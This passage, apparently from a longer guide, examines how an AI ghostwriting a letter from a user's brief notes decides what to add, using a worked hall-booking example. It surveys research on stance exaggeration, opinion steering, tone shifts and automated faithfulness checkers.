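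An AI can't safely rely on guessing where these limits are. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested prompts that left out requirements and found that models met 41.1% of the unstated requirements anyway, but only 22.9% of conditional ones, which apply only in some circumstances. Which requirements a model guessed also depended on the rest of the prompt, and model updates broke unstated requirements almost twice as often as stated ones. An AI that leaves out Ana's hospital visits this month might therefore mention one next month, even though her notes are just as brief. A standing instruction never to reveal medical appointments would be more reliable.

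### How sure the AI needs to be

For the additions that remain, the AI has to decide how much confidence is enough. Let *p* be the probability that Ana would want a particular line in the letter. Let *b* be the benefit of including it if she does, and *c* the cost of including it if she doesn't, both compared with leaving it out. Including the line is worthwhile on average when the expected benefit is larger than the expected cost:

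*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

Multiplying out the right-hand side and moving the *p* terms to the left gives *p* × (*b* + *c*) > *c*, so the AI should add the line only if

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

Note that *p* isn't the probability that the line is true, which for the hospital visit is close to 1.

Suppose that naming the right date has a benefit of 1, because it saves Ana and Marco some emails. If the AI books the 21st outright and Ana doesn't want it, she has to cancel on Marco again, which we can count as a harm of 9. The AI then needs to be more than 90% sure, since 9 / (1 + 9) = 0.9. If it offers the 21st subject to confirmation, a mistake is less embarrassing. If that harm is 1, the AI needs to be more than 50% sure. These values are illustrative, not measured.

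*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the same reasoning to LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook. LookOut read the user's email, estimated the probability that they wanted to arrange something, and then did nothing, asked them, or filled in a calendar appointment. Horvitz assigned a value to acting and to not acting, both when the user wanted help and when they didn't, and calculated the probability at which the two choices were equally good. Below that probability, the assistant should hold back. LookOut's users could see and correct the appointment before saving it, but Ana won't see the letter until after Marco does.

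The same formula can be used to score tests. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if it is, say, more than 90% confident, then giving it one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and minus nine for a mistake. Nine of the ten popular tests listed in the paper gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Training a model to do well on such tests encourages it to guess, and it might then also guess a date for Ana's party.

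It's also unclear whether a model can follow such a threshold. In an earlier experiment, researchers trained a model with penalties like these and found that it behaved much the same whatever threshold they set. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the problem largely to the training method, which compared several attempts at the same question and rescaled their scores. When the attempts received only two different scores, the rescaling cancelled out the size of the penalty, so the model couldn't learn that some mistakes were worse than others.

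He and colleagues removed that rescaling, and their small model did learn to respond to the target. As they raised the target from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on those it answered rose from about 68% to about 81%, still about nine points short of the 90% target. Larger models may do better. But these questions had checkable answers, and Ana may be the only one who knows the right answer about her party.

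Predictions about what an individual thinks tend to be right about 70% of the time, so an AI will rarely have good grounds for 90% confidence in a commitment its principal never mentioned. It should book the 21st outright only if the record nearly settles the matter, for example if Ana wrote to a friend yesterday, "I'll move it to the 21st if Marco's free."

### Who pays for a wrong guess

Suppose the AI estimates a 60% chance that Ana would want the 21st. The day is free and only a week later, but she may need time to recover from whatever happens at the hospital, and her guests may have other plans. The estimate is well below the 90% needed for an outright booking but above the 50% needed for a provisional offer, so on the original numbers the AI should include the offer.

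But those numbers include only Ana's inconvenience. Marco may keep the 21st open for her, turn away another customer, and get nothing if she then says no. If that possibility adds another 1 to the harm, the threshold rises to 2 / (1 + 2), or about 67%, and the offer doesn't meet it.

The benefit may also be too high. If the letter asks Marco which other dates he has, he will probably mention the 21st himself if it's free, so naming it saves less effort. With a benefit of 0.5 and a loss of 2, the threshold is 80%. The AI could protect Marco from a loss by asking him not to hold the date, but then it would have very little reason to name it.

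On balance, the AI should leave the 21st out. Someone who knew that Marco's hall fills up months ahead could reasonably choose different numbers and include it. The more serious risk is that an AI trained on its users' approval will ignore the downsides for Marco, because only Ana rates the product.

The formula also depends on the AI's own estimates. An AI that underestimates the harm of revealing a hospital visit could always conclude that Marco ought to know. It's therefore better to settle questions of authority before weighing anything, so that a convenient estimate can't change the answers.

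### Alternatives to guessing

If a guess doesn't pass, the AI has several other options. For the new date, it could:

- omit the subject and say only that Ana still wants the hall
- stay general, with "Which other dates do you have?"
- mark a suggestion as provisional, with "The 21st might work, but I'd need to confirm it"
- defer to Ana, with "I'll let you know about another date on Friday"
- send nothing until she gets back.

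Staying general works best here because it moves the booking forward without committing Ana to anything. Similarly, when LookOut couldn't work out the exact day of a meeting, it opened the calendar on the most likely week. Horvitz describes the principle as a preference for "doing less" but doing it correctly.

Deferring is slightly riskier than it looks, because "I'll let you know on Friday" is a promise, and Ana may come home on Friday exhausted. Sending nothing makes sense when a delay would do little harm, but Marco needs to know about the 14th by tomorrow so he can offer the hall to somebody else, and Ana has clearly told the AI to let him know. The AI should therefore send the parts it's sure of and hold back the rest.

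Marking a guess as provisional doesn't make it a better guess. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, gave three research agents deliberately vague versions of detailed questions. The agents usually showed no sign of noticing the missing details. When they did notice, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four comparisons, those answers lost more quality than the answers from agents that hadn't noticed. This may be because agents tend to notice only the worst gaps, so the result doesn't show that stating an assumption is harmful, but doing so didn't prevent the loss of quality.

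Wen and colleagues also found that the vaguer questions didn't make the agents' citations less accurate. The agents relied less on the user's words when searching and more on what they had learned in training, and produced well-supported answers to somewhat different questions. A letter could likewise match Ana's calendar in every fact and still arrange a party she doesn't want.

### Three versions of the letter

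A near-verbatim policy changes as little as possible:

> Marco, I can't do the 14th. I still want the hall. Max €4,000. Sorry about last time. Ana

A restrained policy adds ordinary courtesy and whatever the notes clearly imply:

> Hi Marco,
>
> Unfortunately I can't do the 14th, but I'd still like to hire the hall. Which other dates do you have, and what would you charge?
>
> I'm sorry about last time.
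>
> Best,
> Ana

A fully ghostwritten policy aims for the letter that Ana might have written with half an hour to spare:

> Dear Marco,
>
> I hope you and the family are well! I have a hospital appointment on the 14th that I can't move, but I'm still absolutely in love with the hall and would be delighted to take it on the 21st instead. I can go up to €4,000.
>
> I also want to apologise again for cancelling at such short notice in March. I felt terrible about it, and I promise it won't happen again.
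>
> Warmest wishes,
> Ana

The near-verbatim letter reveals the €4,000 limit, even though it looks the safest because the AI has hardly written anything. Copying the notes protects Ana only when every word in them is meant for Marco. The letter also leaves him to suggest the next step. Copying suits close friends who are used to her style, and cases where the exact words matter, such as a message to a lawyer.

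The ghostwritten letter is the warmest and probably the most likely to please Marco. It also contains at least ten guesses:

- that Ana would ask after his family
- that she wants him to know about the hospital visit
- that she can't move the appointment
- that she loves the hall
- that she will take the 21st
- that the limit is for him to see
- that she has apologised before
- that "last time" means the cancellation in March
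- that she felt terrible
- that she wants to promise it won't happen again.

Even if each of the ten guesses independently had a 90% chance of being acceptable to Ana, all ten would be acceptable only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

The line about March shows how an AI can go wrong while trying to be considerate. Suppose Ana's old emails show that she cancelled a booking in March and that her party in June ran past midnight and upset the neighbours. If she is sorry about June, a detailed apology for March will seem strange, and Marco may wonder whether she remembers the party. "I'm sorry about last time" avoids this problem. Marco presumably knows what happened, so it tells him nearly as much as a correct, detailed apology would.

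Full ghostwriting is reasonable when Ana will read the draft first, or when mistakes matter little, as in a thank-you note for a scarf. For an unreviewed message about money and dates, the restrained letter is the best default. Its question about the price is an inference, since Ana never told the AI to ask. But she wouldn't need a limit if she and Marco had already agreed on a price, and asking doesn't commit her to paying anything.

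### When a restrained letter sounds cold

One could object that restraint misrepresents people too. Someone who types "can't do the 14th" to an AI is saving time, and may be relying on the AI to add the warmth she would show Marco in person. If she has already let him down once and he receives four blunt sentences, he could conclude that she doesn't care, an impression she would reject as firmly as a promise the AI had invented.

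The formula helps explain why this is a good objection to the near-verbatim letter. Leaving courtesies out can make Ana sound rude, which increases the benefit of including them. If a friendly greeting has a benefit of 1 when Ana wants it and a harm of 0.1 when she doesn't, the AI needs to be only about 9% sure that she would want it. Almost every ordinary courtesy meets that threshold, which is why the restrained letter contains "Hi Marco", "unfortunately" and "Best".

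The AI can also infer a suitable tone from Ana's notes. She apologised unprompted and made clear that she still wanted the hall, so she probably cares about staying on good terms. The AI can convey that through word choice without making new claims about her feelings. "I'd still like to hire the hall" is friendlier than "I still want the hall" without committing her to anything more, but "I felt terrible about it" reports an emotion she may not have had. The AI should also consider how she usually writes to Marco. If she has always sent him two lines with no greeting, a suddenly affectionate message could worry him more than a short note would.

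The objection is harder to answer when warmth is the whole purpose of the message. If Ana's notes were "Marco's mum died, write to him", a restrained letter could offer condolences and little else. Marco might find that cold, but an invented memory of his mother would be much worse. The AI could look for something Ana has already said to Marco about his mother, or send two simple sentences now and suggest that Ana write properly when she gets back.

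A ten-minute speech causes a similar problem, because four notes and a few courtesies aren't enough to fill it. If Ana has already taken public positions on the subject in front of similar audiences, the AI can draw on those. If she hasn't, it should write a shorter speech or wait for her rather than invent opinions to fill the time.

### Keeping a log

As it writes, the AI should record where each part of the letter came from:

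| Part of the letter | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| "Hi Marco" and "Best, Ana" | Convention, and her earlier emails to him |
| "Unfortunately I can't do the 14th" | Notes; "unfortunately" fits with her still wanting the hall |
| "but I'd still like to hire the hall" | Notes |
| "Which other dates do you have, and what would you charge?" | Inferred from "still want the hall" and "max 4k" |
| "I'm sorry about last time" | Notes |

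It should also record what it held back (here, the €4,000 limit, the hospital visit and the 21st) and why. Ana can't spot a missing suggestion by reading the letter, and without that record she might assume that Marco already knows her budget.

She probably won't want to read a table when she gets home. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec recommends putting the key points first and offering a detailed audit trail on request. Ana's summary could be: "I told Marco you can't do the 14th and asked about other dates and prices. I didn't tell him your limit or suggest the 21st."

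The AI should identify the basis for each sentence before writing it, and leave out any sentence that has none. If it writes the letter first, it can usually find a plausible reason for each sentence afterwards. A log can't prevent the AI from misreading the notes, but if Ana did want Marco to know about the €4,000, she can see from the log that the AI took it as a private limit and send him the figure herself.

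## How language models change a message while writing it

A letter can change the meaning of the principal's notes even when a log traces every sentence back to them. If Ana's AI turned "still want the hall" into "I'm determined to have the hall", the log would list her notes as the basis, and Marco might raise his price. Several recent studies measure how often models make such changes without being asked. The most worrying result for people who write brief notes is that models rarely keep mild opinions mild.

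### Mild opinions become strong ones

In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tested whether a position stays the same when AI both writes a message and reads it. They gave a model a debate proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The model wrote an argument of up to 100 words for that position. In a second call, they gave the same model the argument without the original instruction, and it picked which of the five positions the argument expressed. They repeated this 100 times for each position on each of 112 propositions, with nine models.

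Their main measure, the *stance preservation rate*, is how often the position read back matches the position given, averaged over all the propositions and all five positions. Random picking would score 0.2 and perfect preservation 1. With default prompts, none of the nine models got above 0.7. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| Position given | Read back correctly | Most common error |
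| --- | --- | --- |
| Agree strongly | 0.996 | Almost none |
| Agree | 0.147 | "Agree strongly" (0.777) |
| Neutral | 0.703 | Taking a side (0.297) |
| Disagree | 0.136 | "Disagree strongly" (0.863) |
| Disagree strongly | 0.982 | Almost none |

Its stance preservation rate is the average of the middle column: (0.996 + 0.147 + 0.703 + 0.136 + 0.982) / 5 ≈ 0.593.

Liu and colleagues use the term *polarization* for turning a mild position into a strong one on the same side. It made up about four-fifths of GPT-5.4's errors. *Deviation from neutrality* turns a neutral position into support or opposition, and *flipping* turns agreement into disagreement or the reverse. GPT-5.4 flipped positions less than 2% of the time overall, but two of the weaker models did so about 18% of the time.

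Mild positions are probably preserved least well because reasons don't show how strongly someone holds a view. A person who slightly favours a fuel tax and a person who campaigns for one can give the same three arguments but differ in their hedges and concessions. A model that fills 100 words with arguments for the tax will sound committed to it. The prompt also told models not to mention the position's label, which may have discouraged simple signals such as "I somewhat agree". Strong positions also have an advantage because nothing lies beyond them on the scale. A model that made every argument as forceful as possible would preserve strong positions perfectly, so the 0.996 isn't much evidence that models match the strength of a person's view.

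Some of the errors, though, occur when the model reads the arguments. Nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", 20 for each position. For the 20 arguments that were supposed to disagree, most of the readers chose "disagree" every time, while GPT-5.4 read all 20 as strong disagreement. The errors for "agree" came from the writing, since all 20 arguments opposed abandoning AI. One began, "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully." The model seems to have taken mild support for abandoning AI as support for regulating it.

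This check covered only one proposition, and a rather unusual one to put to an AI, but it suggests that 0.593 understates how faithfully GPT-5.4 writes for human readers. The figure is more relevant if the recipient also uses AI. Ruth's assistant might summarise a gentle refusal as a firm one, even if the letter was fine.

Röttger and colleagues used human readers throughout, so machine misreading can't explain the exaggeration they found, which came to 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. Writers' apparent confidence also rose by 7.8 points. Across 20 rated qualities, including clarity, warmth and anger, ratings moved by an average of 10.2 points when the model worked from bullet points and 4.8 points when it rewrote a full paragraph. Not all of this was harmful, since the largest single change was that the text seemed more informative. But the bullet points, in which people listed reasons for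 their opinion, are the closest thing in these studies to a principal's notes, so the comparison is good evidence that expanding notes distorts more than editing finished prose does.

### Why heavy users' essays became more neutral

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. A random 55 could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked, and the other 45 had no AI. The researchers classed 28 of the 55 as light users, who avoided the model or mostly asked it for information and criticism. The other 27 were heavy users, who had it generate much of their text. The share of essays that took neither side was 69% higher among heavy users than in the group without AI.

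Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as everyone else. A principal's satisfaction with a letter is therefore weak evidence that it sounds like them.

The researchers randomised access to the model, but people chose how heavily to use it. Those with no firm view about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write their essay, and might have written a neutral one without it.

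Even if the effect is real, it doesn't contradict the findings on exaggeration. Liu and colleagues told the model which position to argue, and the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study supplied a rating, reasons or a whole paragraph. Someone who just asks for an essay about money and happiness doesn't give the model a side to argue, and chatbots often respond to such requests by describing both sides. The choice of model can't fully explain the difference, because Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini and found that it mostly polarized. The studies also used different measures. Abdulhai and colleagues had an AI judge label each essay as for, against or neutral, so an essay that went from mild to strong support would count as unchanged.

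Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, an AI working from notes will tend to overstate the opinions in them and add bland opinions where the notes have none. Ruth could get a firmer no than the principal intended, followed by a balanced sentence about the merits of panels, expressing a view the principal never had.

### Small edits that change the argument

Abdulhai and colleagues also tested models on essays in which people had already written down their views. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 students wrote essays about self-driving cars and revised them after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to compare each model's revision with the student's own. The five instructions they used were to improve the essay generally, make only necessary edits, correct the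 grammar, complete the essay, or expand it.

To measure changes in meaning, the researchers converted each essay into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. The models moved them further and mostly in the same direction, towards a region that contained no human essays. Completing and expanding caused the largest shifts, but the models also made sizeable shifts when told to edit as little as possible. Under that instruction, they used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns. The students' revisions typically changed the use of either by less than 5%.

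One student argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, instructed to fix only the grammar, changed this to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". That reverses the student's reason but leaves the conclusion unchanged, so the sentence no longer makes sense.

Expanding a message can also remove parts of it. Another student joked that self-driving cars sound like something out of *Back to the Future*. Gemini's expanded version dropped the joke and added that the cars' spread "presents a complex dual potential". If this happened to a principal's message, the recipient would get an uncharacteristic hedge instead of a line that sounded like the principal.

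Embeddings respond to style as well as meaning, so a long arrow on the researchers' charts doesn't prove that the argument changed. The minimal-edit results are also harder to interpret because some of the expert comments asked for changes to claims and evidence. But the comments don't explain all of the changes, since the models changed the emotional tone even more when the researchers left the comments out.

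### Which way the opinions move

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, found that models also push texts in particular directions. Unlike exaggeration, this affects people on opposite sides of an issue differently. The researchers had nine models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, explicitly telling them to preserve the original voice and meaning. Classifiers scored each post before and after, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

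When Google's Gemma 3 12B improved posts from Twitter, it shifted them in favour of every topic except atheism. The topics included feminism, abortion, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Because the posts became more favourable to both Clinton and Trump, the shift probably reflects a general tendency towards positive language as well as any political leaning. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, although a few combinations of model and topic had no clear shift.

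A developer can't reliably find these shifts by asking a model for its opinions. The models' answers to direct questions correlated only moderately (0.41) with how they shifted posts. For example, their answers about atheism were favourable, but they made other people's posts less favourable to it.

The system prompt, instructions that a product's developer writes and users usually don't see, can change the direction in which a model shifts a message. When the researchers added ideological viewpoints to the prompt, the shift in favour of abortion weakened as the viewpoint became more conservative, and eventually reversed.

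They also audited a real product, the "Explain this post" button on X, which has the chatbot Grok add context to other people's posts. Using 78 posts about abortion, half pro-life and half pro-choice, they found that Grok's claims supported the pro-life posts more often, by about 24 percentage points. Most of that gap came from a general guideline in X's prompt to provide insights "challenging mainstream narratives". The audit covered only one topic, and explaining a post isn't the same as writing one. But if an assistant writing on someone's behalf had a similar line in its system prompt, that person couldn't easily find out it was there.

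Tsirtsis and colleagues then simulated what happens when many people use the same model. At each step, a simulated user's opinion is a weighted average of the one they started with and those they see in other people's posts. The AI shifts the posts, readers move towards the shifted versions, and the AI then shifts their posts in turn. In a simple case, everyone uses the AI, everyone gives weight λ to their starting opinion, and influence is evenly balanced across the network. If the AI moves each opinion a fraction *s* of the way towards its own neutral point, the long-run change in average opinion is the change from a single round of rewriting multiplied by

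(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ) × *s*)

With λ = 0.3 and *s* = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.9. In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with shifts estimated from Gemma's rewrites, it reached 8.9 in the most extreme setting.

These simulations assume that people who adopt the AI use it for every post and never correct its wording, and that readers take what they see at face value. The researchers haven't observed the effect on a real platform. The effect hardly matters for one letter to Ruth, but it gives a company with millions of users a reason to care about shifts too small for any user to notice.

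### Warmer, more formal and longer

Models also change tone in a predictable direction. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), people and models played a game in which a human resources officer writes difficult emails, such as one refusing a new employee a private office. The researchers had an AI rate over 600 emails for formality and empathy, and its ratings agreed well with human ratings. The models' emails were nearly all formal and empathetic, while people's varied much more. When a model rewrote a person's email, it made it more formal and empathetic, and it changed the curt, casual emails most.

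This often helped. People passed 23.5% of their attempts, compared with 48% and 54% for the two best models, and a model's rewrite of a human email sometimes beat both. But GPT-4o played the recipients and decided who passed, so the results show what works on an AI reader. Some of the players' curtness also came from annoyance at failing repeatedly. In real correspondence, annoyance may be part of the message. Someone who has complained to a builder four times may want the fifth letter to sound angry, in which case a warm one would misrepresent them.

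Rewriting also makes people seem more alike. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, AI added 18.3 points of apparent confidence to writers who seemed unsure, but only 2.6 to those who already seemed confident. Rewriting therefore misrepresents a hesitant principal more than a self-assured one, at least if the hesitation was sincere.

The clearest evidence that language models lengthen a message comes from doctors. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Answers they wrote from scratch averaged about 90 characters. When they started from a GPT-4o draft they could edit directly, their final answers averaged 335. One surgeon said that if a patient asked about swimming after the operation, he would say "no", whereas the AI gave the same answer at great length.

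The surgeons edited only 24% of those drafts. One of them left in advice to wait a week before washing the hair, although he would have said two weeks, because it was "not completely wrong". His patients would have received the model's advice under his name. But other surgeons, who didn't know how the answers had been produced, rated the AI-assisted ones more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm. Some of the short answers were too short. Patients didn't rate any of the answers, so it isn't clear whether they would have preferred the extra detail.

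*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) examines what the extra text contains by comparing clinicians' replies to patients' messages with drafts by three small models. A medical assessment appeared in 89% of the drafts and a treatment plan in 82%, compared with 34% and 19% of the clinicians' replies. Only 2% of the drafts included questions about symptoms, compared with 36% of the clinicians' replies. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug was worried about constant nausea. The AI suggested telling her that the drug might require some adjustment in diet. A doctor replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

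An AI writing to Marco could make the same mistake by proposing a solution where Ana would have asked a question. It might not have enough information about her to avoid this, because competent people write quite different replies. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, they estimated that it would save only 24% of the editing, about the same as the best AI drafts.

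### What a better prompt can fix

**Exaggerated opinions** are hard to prevent with a simple instruction. Röttger and colleagues gave the model a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance. The AI's text made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme without the instruction and 6.2 points more extreme with it, but the difference could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues tried several prompts on GPT-4o-mini, including worked examples and an instruction to compare the draft with the intended position and revise it. The model's stance preservation rate stayed between 0.56 and 0.59.

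GPT-5.4 responded better. Asking it to compare and revise raised its rate from 0.593 to 0.613, and asking it to do so as an impartial reviewer raised the rate to 0.637. Adding medium reasoning effort raised it to 0.775. "Agree" was then preserved 72% of the time instead of 15%, and "disagree" 67% instead of 14%, although "neutral" fell from 70% to 61%. The model also reasoned more when reading the arguments, so some of the improvement may have come from better reading. Still, extra reasoning is probably worth using, where available, for letters that state opinions.

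Röttger and colleagues got a larger reduction in exaggeration, 55%, by generating several drafts and using specially trained models to pick the one closest to the writer's own stance. However, the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's text to their own fell from 59% to 49%. The chosen drafts also sounded less confident and less clear, which writers didn't like. A company that judges its product by how much users like the text would therefore have a reason not to use this method.

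**Invented or bland opinions** have a more promising remedy. The person can tell the model their position or ask it to leave the subject out. The experiment on money and happiness didn't test this. Participants who used AI lightly wrote essays much like those of people without AI, but they mostly wrote the text themselves, and a person who sends notes wants the model to do that writing.

Shifts in a particular direction persisted even when the model was told to preserve meaning. A counterbalancing instruction can reduce these shifts, but it can also overcorrect. An instruction that corrects the slant in letters about abortion might introduce one in letters about school uniforms, so a developer would have to test it on each topic.

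Models do less unwanted rewriting when asked for minimal edits, which changed the essays less than expansion did. Some still remains, as with the student whose argument was reversed. If a phrase in the notes matters, such as "maybe next yr", the prompt should include an instruction to keep "maybe". Whether the model did so is easy to check afterwards.

**Tone** is easier to control with examples than with descriptions. Nguyen and colleagues asked the model Qwen 3 to rewrite its emails with the lowest possible formality and empathy, and it failed. When they included curt emails by real people, more of its rewrites were curt. A principal's own past messages to the same recipient would be the natural examples.

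Length is awkward to fix once the draft is written. When the surgeons could change drafts only by giving the AI instructions, the answers they changed took an average of 2.6 instructions each, and two took seven. A word limit at the start might avoid this, though Sharma and colleagues didn't try one.

Prompting a model to add content is easier than prompting it to leave out content nobody requested. When Seegmiller and colleagues described the usual parts of a clinician's reply in the prompt, the share of drafts that asked about symptoms rose from 2% to 26%, but 94% still contained an assessment and 79% a treatment plan. Training the models on examples of better and worse replies reduced assessments to 28% of drafts and treatment plans to 31%, while 29% of drafts asked about symptoms. Most people who write prompts can't retrain a model, but they could explicitly forbid particular content.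 That might work better than the researchers' prompt, because their prompt included assessments and plans among the usual parts of a reply.

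## Checking a finished message against the notes

Better prompts reduce the changes a model makes while writing but don't prevent them all, so the AI should compare the finished message with the notes before sending it. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes an outreach message in which an AI credited a lawyer with litigating an appeal decision he had only written about. The sentence read naturally, and the message was sent without being checked.

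Researchers who study automatic summaries have worked for years on how to check that a short text says only what a longer one supports. Many of their methods also apply to expansions, though an expansion needs a somewhat different test.

### Errors that contradict and errors that add

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) divides a summary's errors into two kinds. An *intrinsic* error contradicts or distorts something in the source, while an *extrinsic* error adds something the source doesn't contain. In one example, systems summarized a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One called his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", an intrinsic error because it combined a person and an office from the article in a way the article didn't support. Another gave Goldsmith the first name Nigel,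 an extrinsic error because that name appears nowhere in the article.

In Ana's reply to Marco about the hall, "I can't do the 15th" would be an intrinsic error, since the date in her notes is the 14th. The hospital visit would be an extrinsic error.

The researchers had people mark errors in one-sentence summaries of 500 articles. More than 70% of the summaries from each of four systems contained at least one error, and most of the errors were extrinsic. Those systems are long obsolete, but newer ones still have this problem. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard from the company Vectara on which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI added unsupported content to 6.5% to 19.2% of summaries in October 2026.

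About 77% of the BBC journalists' own summaries also contained something the article didn't support. The journalists wrote them as introductions and often included true background information. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions if they are true and improve the summary. That rule is too loose for Ana's letter, because it would allow the hospital visit.

### Three ways to check a text

A text entails a statement if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the statement. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) explains that an entailment checker treats the source as the premise and the new text as the hypothesis. A model then estimates whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the note "Can't do the 14th" entails "I'm not free on the 14th" and contradicts "See you on the 14th", but it neither entails nor contradicts "I have a hospital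 appointment".

In the 2020 study, entailment scores had a correlation of 0.43 with human judgments of faithfulness, compared with at most 0.20 for ROUGE, a standard measure that counts words shared with a reference summary. But entailment is easy to game, since a text always entails its own first sentence. An AI that copied the note "max 4k" into the letter unchanged would pass.

In a question-answering check, software generates questions and answers from the finished message, then tries to answer the same questions from the notes. If the letter says Ana wants the 21st, one question might be "Which date does Ana want?" Her notes contain no answer, so the checker flags the date. Taking questions from the notes and looking for answers in the letter can also reveal what the AI left out.

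This worked badly in 2020, with a correlation of only 0.04. One system had written that a coal mine collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The software generated a question about what type of mine had collapsed, found the answer "coal" in the article, and counted a match. A question about the cause might have exposed the nonsense, but the software might not have generated one.

*FActScore* (2023) splits a text into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each one against a source. The score is the share of facts that the source supports. "I'd like the hall on the 21st for 60 people" contains at least three atomic facts: the speaker wants the hall, the speaker wants it on the 21st, and 60 people are coming.

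This is the most useful of the three for letters because it shows which statement to fix. Other methods can check the statements once the text is split. However, *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists two assumptions behind the score that often fail in letters: that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, and that every fact matters equally.

### How good the checkers are now

The LLM-AggreFact benchmark tests grounded factuality, which *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* defines as whether a given document logically supports a statement. The benchmark contains 29,320 statements from 11 datasets, all labelled by people. It scores checkers by *balanced accuracy*, the average of how often they accept supported statements and how often they reject unsupported ones, so a checker that accepted everything would score 50%. In mid-November 2026, the best system on the leaderboard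 scored about 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson report the same figure for GauntletScore, which their company sells.

Two checkers with similar scores can make different mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a much cheaper specialised model, on 495 statements from the benchmark. Both scored between 73% and 74%, but Astra approved 14% of the unsupported statements and Jev approved 23%. For a letter that nobody will review, the rate of wrong approvals matters more than the average score, because the AI can't take back a false promise once Marco has read it, whereas it can usually delete a true statement that the checker wrongly rejects.

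Checkers have particular trouble catching a single wrong detail in an otherwise correct text, a likely kind of mistake in a letter. On news summaries of several sentences, the six systems with the highest overall averages scored only 64–68%. GauntletScore scored 76%, partly because it read the summaries one sentence at a time, but it still caught only 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries.

Examples of past mistakes can help a checker a lot. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) found that the best ordinary method reached 69% on FaithBench, a deliberately difficult set of AI-written summaries. When they showed the judging model nine other summaries of the same article with human-marked errors, it reached 84%. Ana has no marked letters to Marco. An assistant could save her corrections to other letters and give those to the checker,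 though they would probably help less.

The human labels behind these scores are also imperfect. Most benchmarks treat a summary as faithful only if every sentence is. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people apply that rule by having five language models judge each sentence separately. In one group of summaries that people had called faithful, 40% contained a sentence that all five models rejected. In three other groups, the figure was between 2% and 14%. A person reviewed samples of the rejected sentences and found that 50% to 89% were real errors, depending on the group. People seem to have judged at least some summaries as a whole. If developers tune a checker to match such labels, it may accept a letter with one unfaithful sentence, even if that sentence contains a promise.

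AI judges also agree only moderately with experts. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two models rated how consistent summaries were with their sources. Their agreement with experts was 0.64 and 0.53, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

None of these benchmarks consists of letters written from notes. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of many such detectors, argues that a score depends on both the detector and the benchmark, so a checker that gets 79% on news and reference articles could do better or worse on Ana's letter.

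### Claims that become broader

Summaries can also go wrong by stretching a true claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes:

- a finding about particular people becomes a claim about a whole category
- a past-tense result becomes a present-tense one
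- a description becomes a recommendation.

In one case, researchers reported that weekly doses of dulaglutide improved blood sugar control more than a placebo over 26 weeks in youths with type 2 diabetes. The model LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients, leaving out the weekly dosing, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period.

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt, while the Claude models didn't differ significantly from the original texts in how broadly they generalized. On medical articles that experts had also summarized, the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of overgeneralization compared with simply asking for a summary. These models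 are now old, so the rates may have changed.

The study treated any broadening as an error, whether or not the broader claim was true. The same rule makes sense for letters. "Can't do the 14th" shouldn't become "I can't do weekends", even if the 14th is a Saturday and Ana is usually busy on weekends. "Still want the hall" shouldn't become "You should keep the hall free for me".

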